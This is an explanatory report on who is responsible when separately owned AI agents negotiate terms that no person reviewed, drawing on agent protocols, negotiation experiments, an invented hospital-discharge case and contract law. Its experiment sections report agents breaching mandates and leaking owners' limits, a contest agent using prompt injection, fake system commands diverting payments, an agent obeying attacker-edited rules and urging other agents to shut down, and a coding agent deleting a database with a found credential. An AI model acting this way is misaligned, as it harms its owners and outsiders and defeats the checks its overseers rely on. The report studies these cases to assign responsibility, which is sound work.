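# Responsibility for decisions negotiated between AI agents with different owners

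## How can separately owned AI agents reach a decision that nobody made?

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little human input at each step. A chatbot can draft a letter to a supplier for its user to send, but an agent can also send the letter, read the reply and place the order. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports no consensus on a definition and focuses on the features that matter for liability: how far the software runs without human intervention, whether it chooses its own steps, and what it can change in the world through its tools.

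*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how an agent works as a loop. A language model plans a step, the program around it turns the plan into an action such as a database query or a message, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next step. The report uses "negotiates" to mean that an agent's outputs would count as negotiating if a person produced them, without implying understanding or intent.

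An agent's owner, which computer scientists usually call its "principal", is the person or organisation for whose purposes it acts, whatever their legal role. The owner gives the agent a mandate, meaning its goals, limits and permissions. For example, in the "human not present" mode of AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical standard for purchases by agents, the user approves constraints in advance. The agent then finds a purchase and signs the finished order with its own cryptographic key, and the merchant's software checks the order against the constraints. The user need not see the order before it takes effect. Such a mandate allows a range of outcomes, and the agent chooses one of them. When the agent negotiates with another owner's agent, the outcome also depends on that agent's replies.

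### How offers travel between organisations

Agents from different organisations need a common format for their messages. The best known is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. Its first stable version followed in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes how an exchange runs. Each agent publishes a card, a small file at a fixed web address that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A second agent reads the card and sends a message, which usually opens a task with its own identifier. The task can be in progress, wait for further input, or end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Its output comes back as an "artifact". The agents are opaque to each other, meaning that each sees the other's card, the messages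 and the state of the task, but not the other's model, memory, tools or plan.

A2A carries messages between agents and leaves their content to the parties. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) gives the example of an airline that must house stranded passengers in three competing hotels on one budget. The airline's agent collects offers from the three hotels' agents and answers each with a counter-offer. No hotel may see another's terms, but the price the airline's agent proposes to one hotel depends on what the other two have offered. Each contract is therefore influenced by bargaining that the hotel cannot inspect.

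The same study identifies a gap in the evidence such an exchange leaves. Suppose a compliance service approves an offer, the supplier revises it, and the buyer's agent accepts the revision. The approval is genuine and the buyer's mandate is valid, but neither shows that anyone checked the revised offer. The message format does not close this gap by itself. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 2,500 recorded runs, found nothing in the protocol that reconciles what two agents believe or file.

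Bargaining of this kind was still uncommon in mid-2026, although the infrastructure for it existed. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups and found that companies rarely deliberately connected agents to one another. When an agent did negotiate, it usually dealt with a human, as when Pactum's software negotiates with Walmart's suppliers. The Foundation reports that A2A is in production use in supply chains and finance, but the uses it describes in most detail are handovers, such as a phone's assistant passing a job to an app.

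### One firm's agents and separately owned agents

In many systems with several agents, it is clear who decided. An insurer might run one agent that reads claims, another that checks them for fraud and a third that drafts payments. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, meaning that one organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions, controls the medium through which they communicate, and oversees the whole system. If the system pays the wrong person, the insurer may struggle to find out which component failed. The customer can complain to the insurer without knowing which one it was, because the insurer chose the components, put them together and can switch them off.

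Agents with different owners have no shared authority to settle their disagreements, as Qian, Fang and Li (2026) point out in *MPAC*, a proposal for a coordination protocol. Inside one organisation, a conflict can always go up to someone with authority over both agents. Independent owners instead need mutual agreement, an arbitration rule fixed beforehand or an arbiter whom all sides accept. Qian and colleagues even call A2A a single-owner protocol, because it models one agent delegating work to another. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) presents it as a standard for coordination across organisational boundaries. Both descriptions can hold, because A2A carries messages between organisations but doesn't specify who decides when they want different things.

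Having separate builders is different from having separate owners. In a 2026 blog post on liability, Srinivasan discusses a coordinating agent that picks specialist agents from several companies while it works, so no human chose the combination that carried out the task. Legal rules written for one developer, one deployer and one user are already hard to apply here, but the whole chain still serves the party whose request started it. In a negotiation, the agents serve parties who want different things, and the result can't be traced back to a common request.

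Owners can use contracts to supply some of what they lack. Reid and colleagues describe "federated" arrangements in which organisations agree on shared vocabulary, standards of conduct, dispute procedures and the allocation of liability before their agents interact. Such agreements may settle matters among the owners, but they give less protection to outsiders harmed by the deal because, as IMDA notes, people who are not parties to a contract generally cannot enforce its protections.

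### How an outcome escapes its owners

The simplest way is through compromise. A buyer's agent opens at €80 with delivery in ten days, the seller's agent at €120 with delivery in thirty, and after a dozen messages they agree on €100, twenty days and a late-delivery penalty that neither owner had thought about. One of the agents must have sent the final offer, but neither owner proposed its terms. Each owner had set a range, and the agent chose an offer within it in response to the other agent's messages.

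When AI agents agree on terms and nobody looks at the result, no person on any side has considered those terms and chosen them. Only in this sense did nobody make the decision. Companies have always delegated in a similar way. A purchasing manager is also given a range and may agree to a deal the board never specified, and everyone says that the company decided. But the manager read the terms and could have refused them. Whether the owners of the AI agents are bound by the deal or must pay for its effects is a separate question.

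A compromise can be harmless, but it can also combine terms that are safe separately and dangerous together. Suppose a manufacturer's agent agrees to ship a chemical without a stabiliser, which is safe on a three-day journey, and a carrier's agent selects a ten-day route, which is safe for stabilised cargo. If the mandates treat cargo and route as separate items, they allow all four combinations, and the agents have chosen the only unsafe one. Each owner can check its own limits and find nothing wrong, because the danger comes from the combination.

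A better mandate would set a conditional limit by barring unstabilised cargo from journeys of more than three days. That limit would have prevented the harm, and an owner who could easily have written it will have trouble claiming that nobody made the decision. But somebody has to foresee that the combination is dangerous, and the agent has to learn the other term, which another organisation controls and may have no reason to disclose.

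*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues that models which are individually well aligned, meaning that they behave as their makers intend, can together produce outcomes that none of them was trained to avoid. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues likewise expect harmful collective behaviour that the properties of single agents do not necessarily predict. Both works are mainly conceptual. The chemical shipment needs far less than they assume, because two ordinary choices are enough to cause it without any strange behaviour emerging.

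Agents can also produce an outcome nobody chose when their reactions feed on each other. Reid and colleagues imagine a market in which many households let agents choose their energy supplier. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and the agents all switch to it at once. The surge in demand makes that supplier raise its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest, which then raises its price too. Each switch makes sense for the household, but no household or supplier wanted the repeated price swings that result. Reid and colleagues compare this to the Flash Crash of 2010, which briefly cut the value of US shares by about $1 trillion. Trading algorithms, though not language models, contributed to that crash.

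A milder version occurs in US health care, where many insurers require prior authorisation, an approval that a doctor must obtain before treatment. Doctors' software now drafts requests and appeals, and insurers' software sorts and evaluates them. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) draws on a workshop where several participants reported "bot wars", automated exchanges that multiply the messages for each request. One round costs an insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and a provider $20 to $30. The reports of bot wars are anecdotes from a closed meeting, and nobody there measured how often exchanges escalate this way. But they show how tools that each side buys to save effort can together create more work.

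### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

Asking who was responsible for a bad outcome can mean several different things. Causal responsibility is the factual question of whose acts or omissions helped cause the outcome. A worn brake can be causally responsible for a crash, and so can software. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which usually depends on what a person knew and could control. Philosophers disagree about whether some harms leave a "responsibility gap", in which no one deserves the full blame.

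Accountability is one party's duty to explain and justify a decision to another party who can impose consequences. *Designing for Accountable Agents (2026)* cites the computer scientists Chopra and Singh, who say that accountability requirements describe how principals ought to act "in each other's eyes". Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or otherwise answer for it.

Blame, the duty to compensate and the duty to justify a decision can fall on different parties. Under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, a manufacturer can owe compensation even if nobody there deserves blame. A hospital may have to justify a decision to its supervisory authority but owe the patient nothing. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas and colleagues, 2026) points out that meeting European regulatory requirements may inform a court's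 assessment but does not determine whether the care was reasonable.

An AI agent can cause harm, but IMDA's working group started from the position that agents are not legal persons and cannot meaningfully be held accountable. Blame, accountability and liability therefore fall on people and organisations, or on no one. The group saw two obstacles to assigning them. The facts are often too costly to establish or are hidden by trade secrets, and even when all the facts are known, it may be unclear who is at fault and in what proportion. An invented case can remove the first obstacle by stipulating the facts, leaving only the second.

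### The discharge case

The following case is invented and set in no particular country, so that English, US, EU and Singapore law can each be applied to the same facts. Some of the technology in it already exists. US rules require many health plans to offer an electronic channel for prior authorisation by January 2027. Axios' *Insurer reviews get an automation boost* (2026) reports that Epic, a large maker of patient-record software, is rolling out a tool that immediately alerts doctors when a procedure needs an insurer's approval. Agents that negotiate a patient's discharge would go much further than this.

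A hospital patient is due to move to a rehabilitation facility. Three AI agents negotiate the transfer, one owned by the hospital, one by the facility and one by the patient's statutory health insurer (an insurer within a compulsory public scheme).

| Owner | Opening position | Part in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Discharge on day 7 | Gave up day 7 |
| Statutory health insurer | Discharge on day 4 | Refused to pay for a night nurse |
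| Rehabilitation facility | Bed free from day 5 | Admitted the patient without a night nurse |

The agents agree to discharge the patient on day 5, with remote monitoring and no night nurse. Every term is within the limits that the owner concerned set for its agent. No person reads the agreement before it takes effect. The patient falls during the night, causing a loss of €300,000.

Discharge on day 7 without a night nurse would have been safe, and so would discharge on day 5 with one. As in the chemical shipment, the agents reached the dangerous combination, which here was day 5 without a nurse. They got there through a compromise that none of them had proposed at the start. Each owner decided to use an agent, set its limits and let its deals take effect without reading them. But nobody at the hospital, the insurer or the facility considered the early discharge and the uncovered night together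 and chose to accept both.

In this version, the facility could have supplied a night nurse if the insurer had paid for one. In a variant, the facility had no night nurse available. The insurer's refusal and the facility's shortage were then each enough to leave the night uncovered, so fixing only one would not have covered it. The hospital's position is the same in both versions, because discharging the patient on day 7 would have kept them safe.

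## How do AI agents behave when they negotiate with each other?

The agents in the discharge case stay within their limits and settle by compromise. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how often real agents do the same. Nearly all involve negotiating the price of goods, and most are simulations without real money.

### A market with real goods

The most realistic trial is reported in *Project Deal* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In short interviews, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings on the company's chat system, haggled and closed deals without consulting their owners. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods. Most employees were content with the results. They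 rated individual deals close to 4 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides.

One agent bought its owner a snowboard he already had. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes and left a lot out, and nobody could step in once trading began. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which staff in six offices traded books, measured how well agents knew their owners' preferences. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners, and less because they traded badly. An agent can therefore follow every instruction and still accept something its owner would have turned down.

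### Agents that exceed their mandates

Some AI agents break their instructions when they negotiate. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggle over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and homes. Nine models played both roles against one another and against themselves at five budget levels, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations. The buyer's agent was told to accept only a price within budget, but Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over budget in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and o3, the best bargainer of the nine, in 2.7%. Sellers' agents sold below cost in 0.3% to 7.9% of cases, depending on the model.

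Buyers' agents overspent only when their budgets were below the retail price. At the lowest budget, 20% below the seller's cost, no price suited both sides, and the right result was no deal. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

Buyers' agents also bargained less when they had larger budgets. Agents with the largest budgets won discounts nearly nine percentage points smaller than agents with the smallest budgets did. Some buyers' agents revealed their budget when the seller's agent asked for it, and then paid more than the list price. If an owner sets a generous budget as a precaution, the agent may treat it as a price to aim for.

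*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested newer models and a wider set of duties. Seventeen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each represented a person in 1,435 scenarios. The other side was a script playing, for example, a landlord, an insurer or a hospital billing office. Each mandate set two thresholds, so the agent could accept good offers alone, had to ask its owner about middling ones, and had to refuse anything worse. Depending on the model, agents agreed to terms or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes.

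Liu found that 48% of all agreements breached at least one duty to the owner. This figure covers breaches of confidence as well as unauthorised deals. Some models told the other side the worst terms the owner would accept in 80% of episodes. Liu ran the models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low, which may have made them perform worse. The tasks were feasible, since a simple rule-based program, written with knowledge of how the scenarios worked, got the right outcome without a breach 92% of the time, against 75% for the best model.

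In 30% of Liu's situations, the owner tightened the mandate partway through. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a company lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A better bargaining model would not prevent this, because the fault lies in how the company connected the agent to its permissions system.

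Agents also seem to walk away rarely. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated shop for a year. Only 73 of 12,060 completed sessions with honest suppliers ended without a deal, not counting sessions that the models opened and then abandoned. Agreement is usually sensible for a shop because it needs stock, but when agents bargain over a patient's care, the safest result may be to make no deal and call a human. Refusal was the only correct outcome in a tenth of Liu's scenarios.

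### What decides the terms

Agents running on different models get different deals for the same goods. Alongside its real market, Anthropic secretly ran three simulated copies. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price in the market was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

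The employees did not notice. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. In a real market, each deal has only one version, so people have nothing to compare it with.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap. Compared with negotiations where both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models they tested, weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more and weaker sellers took in 7% to 14% less. Those figures are based on only 39 cases that every pairing completed. In *E-Commerce Bench*, the choice of model affected the price about four times as much as the type of supplier did. An owner chooses only its own agent's model, so it can't control, and usually can't see, part of what determines the terms.

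It is less clear how much the owner's instructions matter. Some Anthropic employees asked their agents to bargain aggressively, and others asked them to be friendly. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices once the analysis controlled for the higher asking prices of the employees who gave them. *Project Swap* also found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

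In a competition run by researchers at MIT, however, the agents' instructions made a large difference to the results even though every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people from more than 50 countries write the instructions. The agents then met in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. Friendly agents reached more deals but got less out of each one. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that got other agents to reveal their bargaining positions.

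The two findings are compatible, because a request for a tougher tone may have little effect, while a detailed procedure or an outright attack can have a large one. The distinction matters for blame, since an owner who tells its agent to extract the other side's secrets contributes to the outcome in a very different way from an owner who asks it to be firm.

Terms can also depend on who replies first. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants or building contractors. They ran each experiment five times, with models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Customers' agents accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely took the third. GPT-4.1 was the most even-handed, accepting the first offer in 60% of cases and the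 third in 13%.

In such a market, a business gains more from a faster server than from a better offer. If agents negotiating a hospital discharge had the same bias, the date could depend on whose message arrived first, which no owner would accept as a reason. The value customers got also fell when the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to talk to more unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers.

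### Harm to outsiders and chain reactions

Most of these studies measure only what the two sides gain. One test by Bansal and colleagues comes closer to measuring harm to outsiders. They gave one business a description that made false claims about its rivals, for example that health inspectors had closed one restaurant and that the FBI was investigating others. The text was disguised as an emergency system command. With GPT-4o and two small open models, attacks of this kind often diverted every payment to the dishonest business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. The rivals lost sales through deals they had no part in. This loss was commercial and simulated, and unlike the harm in the discharge case, it came from deliberate deception.

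*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) looked at how agents set off one another's behaviour. Its six agents had email accounts, chat channels, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail.

A researcher who owned neither of two AI agents told them to answer each other's messages. Neither agent had a rule for when to stop, and the exchange lasted at least nine days. The agents designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had requested, and one of them set up a recurring task to check for new messages indefinitely. The exchange used about 60,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), so it cost little.

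Another researcher persuaded an agent to keep its rules in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher then added new rules, and the agent followed them, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from a chat server. Without being prompted, it also sent the document's link to a second agent, which gave the researcher a way to influence that agent without ever contacting it.

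Agents could also reassure each other on bad grounds. Two of them received an email alleging that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected the claim, but they had checked it by asking for confirmation through the account that the email described as stolen. Each then treated the other's agreement as further proof. Contact between agents also sometimes helped. When one agent complied with a researcher's suspicious requests, another warned it, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy.

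Shapira and colleagues argue that responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent's action triggers another's, which then affects a person. Their study shows that such chains can occur, but it cannot show how often, because the researchers were looking for failures. The agents in these exchanges also appear to have shared an owner and had no opposing interests, so the study is only indirect evidence about negotiation. It is still relevant because agents negotiate through ordinary messages, and such messages can pass a bad rule or a false assurance from one agent to another.

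### How much of this happens in practice

AI agents with different owners still rarely bargain with each other outside experiments. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy". It reports that agents work well when they use one another as tools but struggle when they must deal with one another as equals with separate goals. Tomašev and colleagues likewise describe the large agent networks that worry them as a future prospect.

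In most products already on sale, an agent deals with a person rather than with another agent. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists several, including Pine AI, which disputes bills by phone for its users, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses about prices and availability.

Procurement has gone furthest in using AI to negotiate. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, Walmart adopted Pactum's software in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. They also cite a 2023 news report of AI agents negotiating a legal contract with each other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes that extending bargaining to so many small contracts multiplies systematic errors along with the gains. Other trades have barely started. MIT IDE's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* recounts that students interviewed buyers and sellers on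 a food-trading platform and found that every transaction still went through human brokers making one call at a time.

Hospitals and insurers exchange many automated messages over prior authorisation, but little of this is bargaining. *CHI-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on health administration, sets out the usual steps. A nurse at the insurer compares the clinic's request with clinical criteria and can approve it, ask for more information or pass it to a physician. The physician may call the doctor who made the request, and the clinic can appeal against a refusal.

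Software can handle these documents without negotiating. In 135 tests reported in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), models were given a patient's history and a proposed treatment and wrote the request to the insurer. They could argue for the treatment but had no authority to accept a cheaper one. The reported "bot wars" are also rounds of requests and appeals. An agent bargains when it is allowed to give something up in return for something else, as the hospital's agent does when it gives up day 7. In prior authorisation, the nearest equivalent is the call between the two physicians, who could agree on a different treatment.

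None of these experiments or deployments documents an injury caused by a bargain between agents with different owners. This is weak evidence of safety, because the simulations involved no real patients, Anthropic's staff were trading household goods and books, and the health-care software mostly handled paperwork.

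## Is each owner bound by what its agent agreed?

In law, an "agent" is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. According to the law firm FKKS, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US law that courts often follow, requires both to consent to the arrangement. Software cannot consent or pay damages, so a court that applies agency law to an AI agent is reasoning by analogy.

A court can treat the software like an employee or a broker and ask what the owner authorised it to do. It can also treat the software as a means of communication, like a fax machine, so that whatever it sends is the owner's own message. The owner is usually bound under both approaches, but the results can differ when the agent does something the owner never wanted. A broker who exceeds instructions may fail to bind the client, while a company normally has to stand by the messages it sends.

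A Canadian tribunal has rejected an airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. In that case, cited by FKKS, the chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal held the airline liable, reasoning that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

### Contracts that nobody has read

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms.

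The Model Law on Automated Contracting contains a similar rule and adds others on attribution and unexpected actions. UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission, adopted the text in July 2024 and later published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law is a template and has no force until a country enacts it. The Model Law expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input, as language models do.

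Under article 5 of the Model Law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed on one, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and this attribution cannot be denied solely because the outcome was surprising. The Model Law does not call these systems "autonomous", and article 5 does not call what they do a "decision", to avoid implying that they have a will of their own.

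Under Article 8, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side cannot rely on an automated action if the owner could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the owner did not expect it. If a seller's agent offered a €30,000 scanner for €30, the buyer would probably be unable to enforce the sale. The same rule should prevent a company from enforcing a deal if it hid commands in its messages to make the other agent give in, as the winning entry in MIT's negotiation contest did.

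The hospital in the discharge case could not use this exception. It had set limits that allowed discharge on day 5, so it could have expected that date, and nothing about the date would have given the insurer reason to think the hospital did not expect it.

Companies can also set their own rules by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of such terms, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted.

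Article 8 depends on what the other side knew or should have known, which is hard to apply in practice when that side has also left everything to software.

### A price 250 times the market rate

The Singapore Court of Appeal faced that difficulty in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing offers that kept its market active. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, and the list of open orders gradually thinned out. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay the funds they had borrowed to trade, and it automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

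That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Maxime Boonen, one of its directors, had given its software a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that the program would keep running when the order list was empty. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

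Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the customers had believed they were buying at roughly the market price, and B2C2 had known or should have known of their mistake. The majority of the judges disagreed and held that a contract arose when one algorithm accepted the other's offer, although neither side knew that the trades would happen or on what terms. They drew on a 2007 English case in which the High Court held insurers to policies that software had issued without their knowledge. The parties in Singapore could have bargained for a right to review their deals, but did not.

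The majority also found that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. At common law, a contract survives that kind of mistake. The judges still considered what B2C2 had known and, since software has no knowledge, they looked at the state of mind of its programmer, Boonen, from the time he wrote the program until the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he had set it to profit from that. The court accepted that he had set it mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so the contracts stood.

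Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. He thought such a trader would clearly have seen an error, because Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that nobody had accepted the risk of such an obvious error. He would have let Quoine undo the trades, since this would not harm B2C2 or any outsider.

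Mance relied on equity, a body of rules that lets judges depart from the strict common law to prevent injustice. His solution may not be available in England, because the majority thought the English cases suggested, on balance, that courts there cannot use equity to undo a contract for one side's mistake.

Neither test suits an agent built on a language model. The majority's reasoning depends on deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, so that the programmer's reasons explain the price. Nobody programs the terms that a language model offers in a negotiation. It is also unclear whether the programmer would be the company that trained the model, the firm that built the agent or the employee who typed the mandate, and none of them may have thought about the offer. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that might have "a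 mind of its own".

A court could adapt the majority's test, which also covers the knowledge of the person running the algorithm. The adapted test would apply to an owner who tells an agent to look for other people's errors, or who notices an error and lets the agent continue. But most owners know nothing about a particular deal until it is done, so a court using this test would nearly always uphold the contract.

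Mance's test doesn't depend on how the software works, which makes it easier to apply to a language model. But it applies only when a deal is so strange that any reasonable observer would see an error. Discharge on day 5 without a night nurse looks like an ordinary compromise, and there is no market price to compare it with. Cancelling the contract would also help less than it does in a bitcoin trade, where the coins can be returned, because the patient may already have been hurt in a fall.

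### When an agent exceeds its mandate

The three agents in the discharge case kept to their limits, but the agents in Liu's tests sometimes went beyond theirs. Agency law has rules for humans who do this, and FKKS expects US courts to apply them to software. In Reid and colleagues' example, a company lowered its agent's spending limit to $10,000 during a negotiation. If the agent then signed a $15,000 order, it would have no actual authority, because the company had withdrawn it. But if the company had honoured earlier orders of that size from the agent, the supplier could reasonably believe that the agent still had permission. This is apparent authority, which depends on what the company's own conduct led the supplier to believe. A limit that an owner keeps to itself may therefore give it little protection against the other side. The company can also ratify the order, for example by knowingly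 keeping the goods.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

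Yao proposes that courts examine the log of the step that caused the harm. They would ask whether a person had set an overall goal, whether a chain of ordinary steps led from that goal to the harmful step, and whether the agent's permissions covered it. They would also ask whether the step was high-risk, for instance because it was irreversible or affected outsiders, and whether the agent took it without asking for confirmation.

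The sponsorship served the goal Heyneman had set, which was to get access to Davos, but he had not authorised such a large payment. Yao compares him to a client who tells an independent contractor what result to achieve but not how to achieve it. Such a client is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongful methods. Liability would shift towards the developer or deployer that let the agent make financial commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly let the agent act at its own discretion.

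The result changes if nothing in the log links the harmful step to the user's goal. Yao then borrows the rule that an employer is not liable for an employee on a "frolic", meaning one who has abandoned the job for their own purposes. The user would not be liable, and the developer would face strict liability for a defective product.

These proposals concern who should bear a loss under US tort law, and they do not determine whether the businessman could enforce the sponsorship. A lawyer is not a client's employee either, but can still bind the client to a settlement. Heyneman might therefore owe the money under the rules of apparent authority and have a claim against the agent's maker. The comparison with contractors also gives owners a reason to supervise less, since a client who has less control over how the work is done is less exposed to liability. Yao partly addresses this by assigning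 more blame to users who knowingly turn off confirmation.

On this test, the owners in the discharge case could not say that their agents had exceeded their authority, because each agent pursued its owner's goal on terms the owner had allowed. But moving a patient early is a high-risk step that affects an outsider, so Yao's standard would have required the agents to ask for confirmation first.

### Blaming the software

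A California statute known as AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, limits how owners can defend themselves against an injured person's claim. As FKKS describes it, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

If the discharge case happened in California, the patient could sue all three owners and perhaps the companies that built their agents. None of them could use the defence that its own agent acted autonomously. The patient would still have to prove the claim, and Yao points out that the statute leaves open how to divide responsibility. The hospital could presumably still argue that the insurer caused the fall by refusing to pay for a nurse, because that argument blames another organisation and not an AI system. It is less clear whether the hospital could blame the insurer's agent, since a court might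 have to decide whether the hospital "used" that agent by negotiating with it.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, took a similar position on AI agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson objected to language that makes agents sound human, which he sees as a way for companies to avoid liability. He compared agents to ordinary tools, which nobody blames for carrying out a person's instructions. He wants the FTC to use its existing powers before Congress considers new ones.

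Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, recounts that Ferguson also said companies' audit trails had shown supposedly runaway systems following instructions. Brinsa gives a counterexample from PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Its coding agent had explicit safety rules, but it found a credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database. The agent broke its instructions while staying within the access it had been given. Even so, people had left the credential where the agent could find it and built a system that did not ask for confirmation.

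The remarks show how the FTC's chairman wants to enforce the law, but they do not bind a court. They also fit a negotiation poorly, because nobody told any of the three agents to combine day 5 with an uncovered night. Some laws also require intent, which is hard to find in such a case. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate that this requirement leaves US hacking laws poorly equipped to cover the acts of autonomous agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt existing US law covers rogue agents, even though the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules.

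### What the patient never agreed to

Under contract law, the hospital, the insurer and the facility in the discharge case are fairly clearly bound by what their agents agreed, provided the exchange otherwise meets the requirements for a contract. Each owner chose to negotiate through software, each agent stayed within its limits, and nothing in the terms looked like an obvious error. No owner can withdraw merely because nobody read the agreement.

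The patient's position is different because of privity, the rule that a contract ordinarily gives rights and duties only to the parties who made it. England and Singapore let outsiders enforce some terms meant to benefit them. But two companies cannot use a contract between themselves to take away a third person's right to sue.

Suppose the owners had agreed in advance that the hospital would pay no more than €50,000 for any fall and that the facility would pay the rest. If the hospital is legally responsible for the patient's whole loss of €300,000, the patient can still claim all of it from the hospital. The hospital may then be able to recover €250,000 from the facility under their agreement, but it bears the risk that the facility cannot pay. FKKS notes that such agreements between businesses do not bind consumers or regulators either, which limits how far contracts can allocate liability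 in general.

The Model Law makes the same distinction. Parties can agree on an attribution procedure under article 7, but it applies only "as between the parties to a contract". Under article 10, using an automated system does not by itself excuse a party from the consequences of breaking a legal rule. The hospital therefore keeps whatever duties it owed the patient before it handed the negotiation to an agent. To be compensated for a breach of those duties, the patient will usually have to prove under tort law that the breach caused the fall.

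## Which owners caused the harm under tort law?

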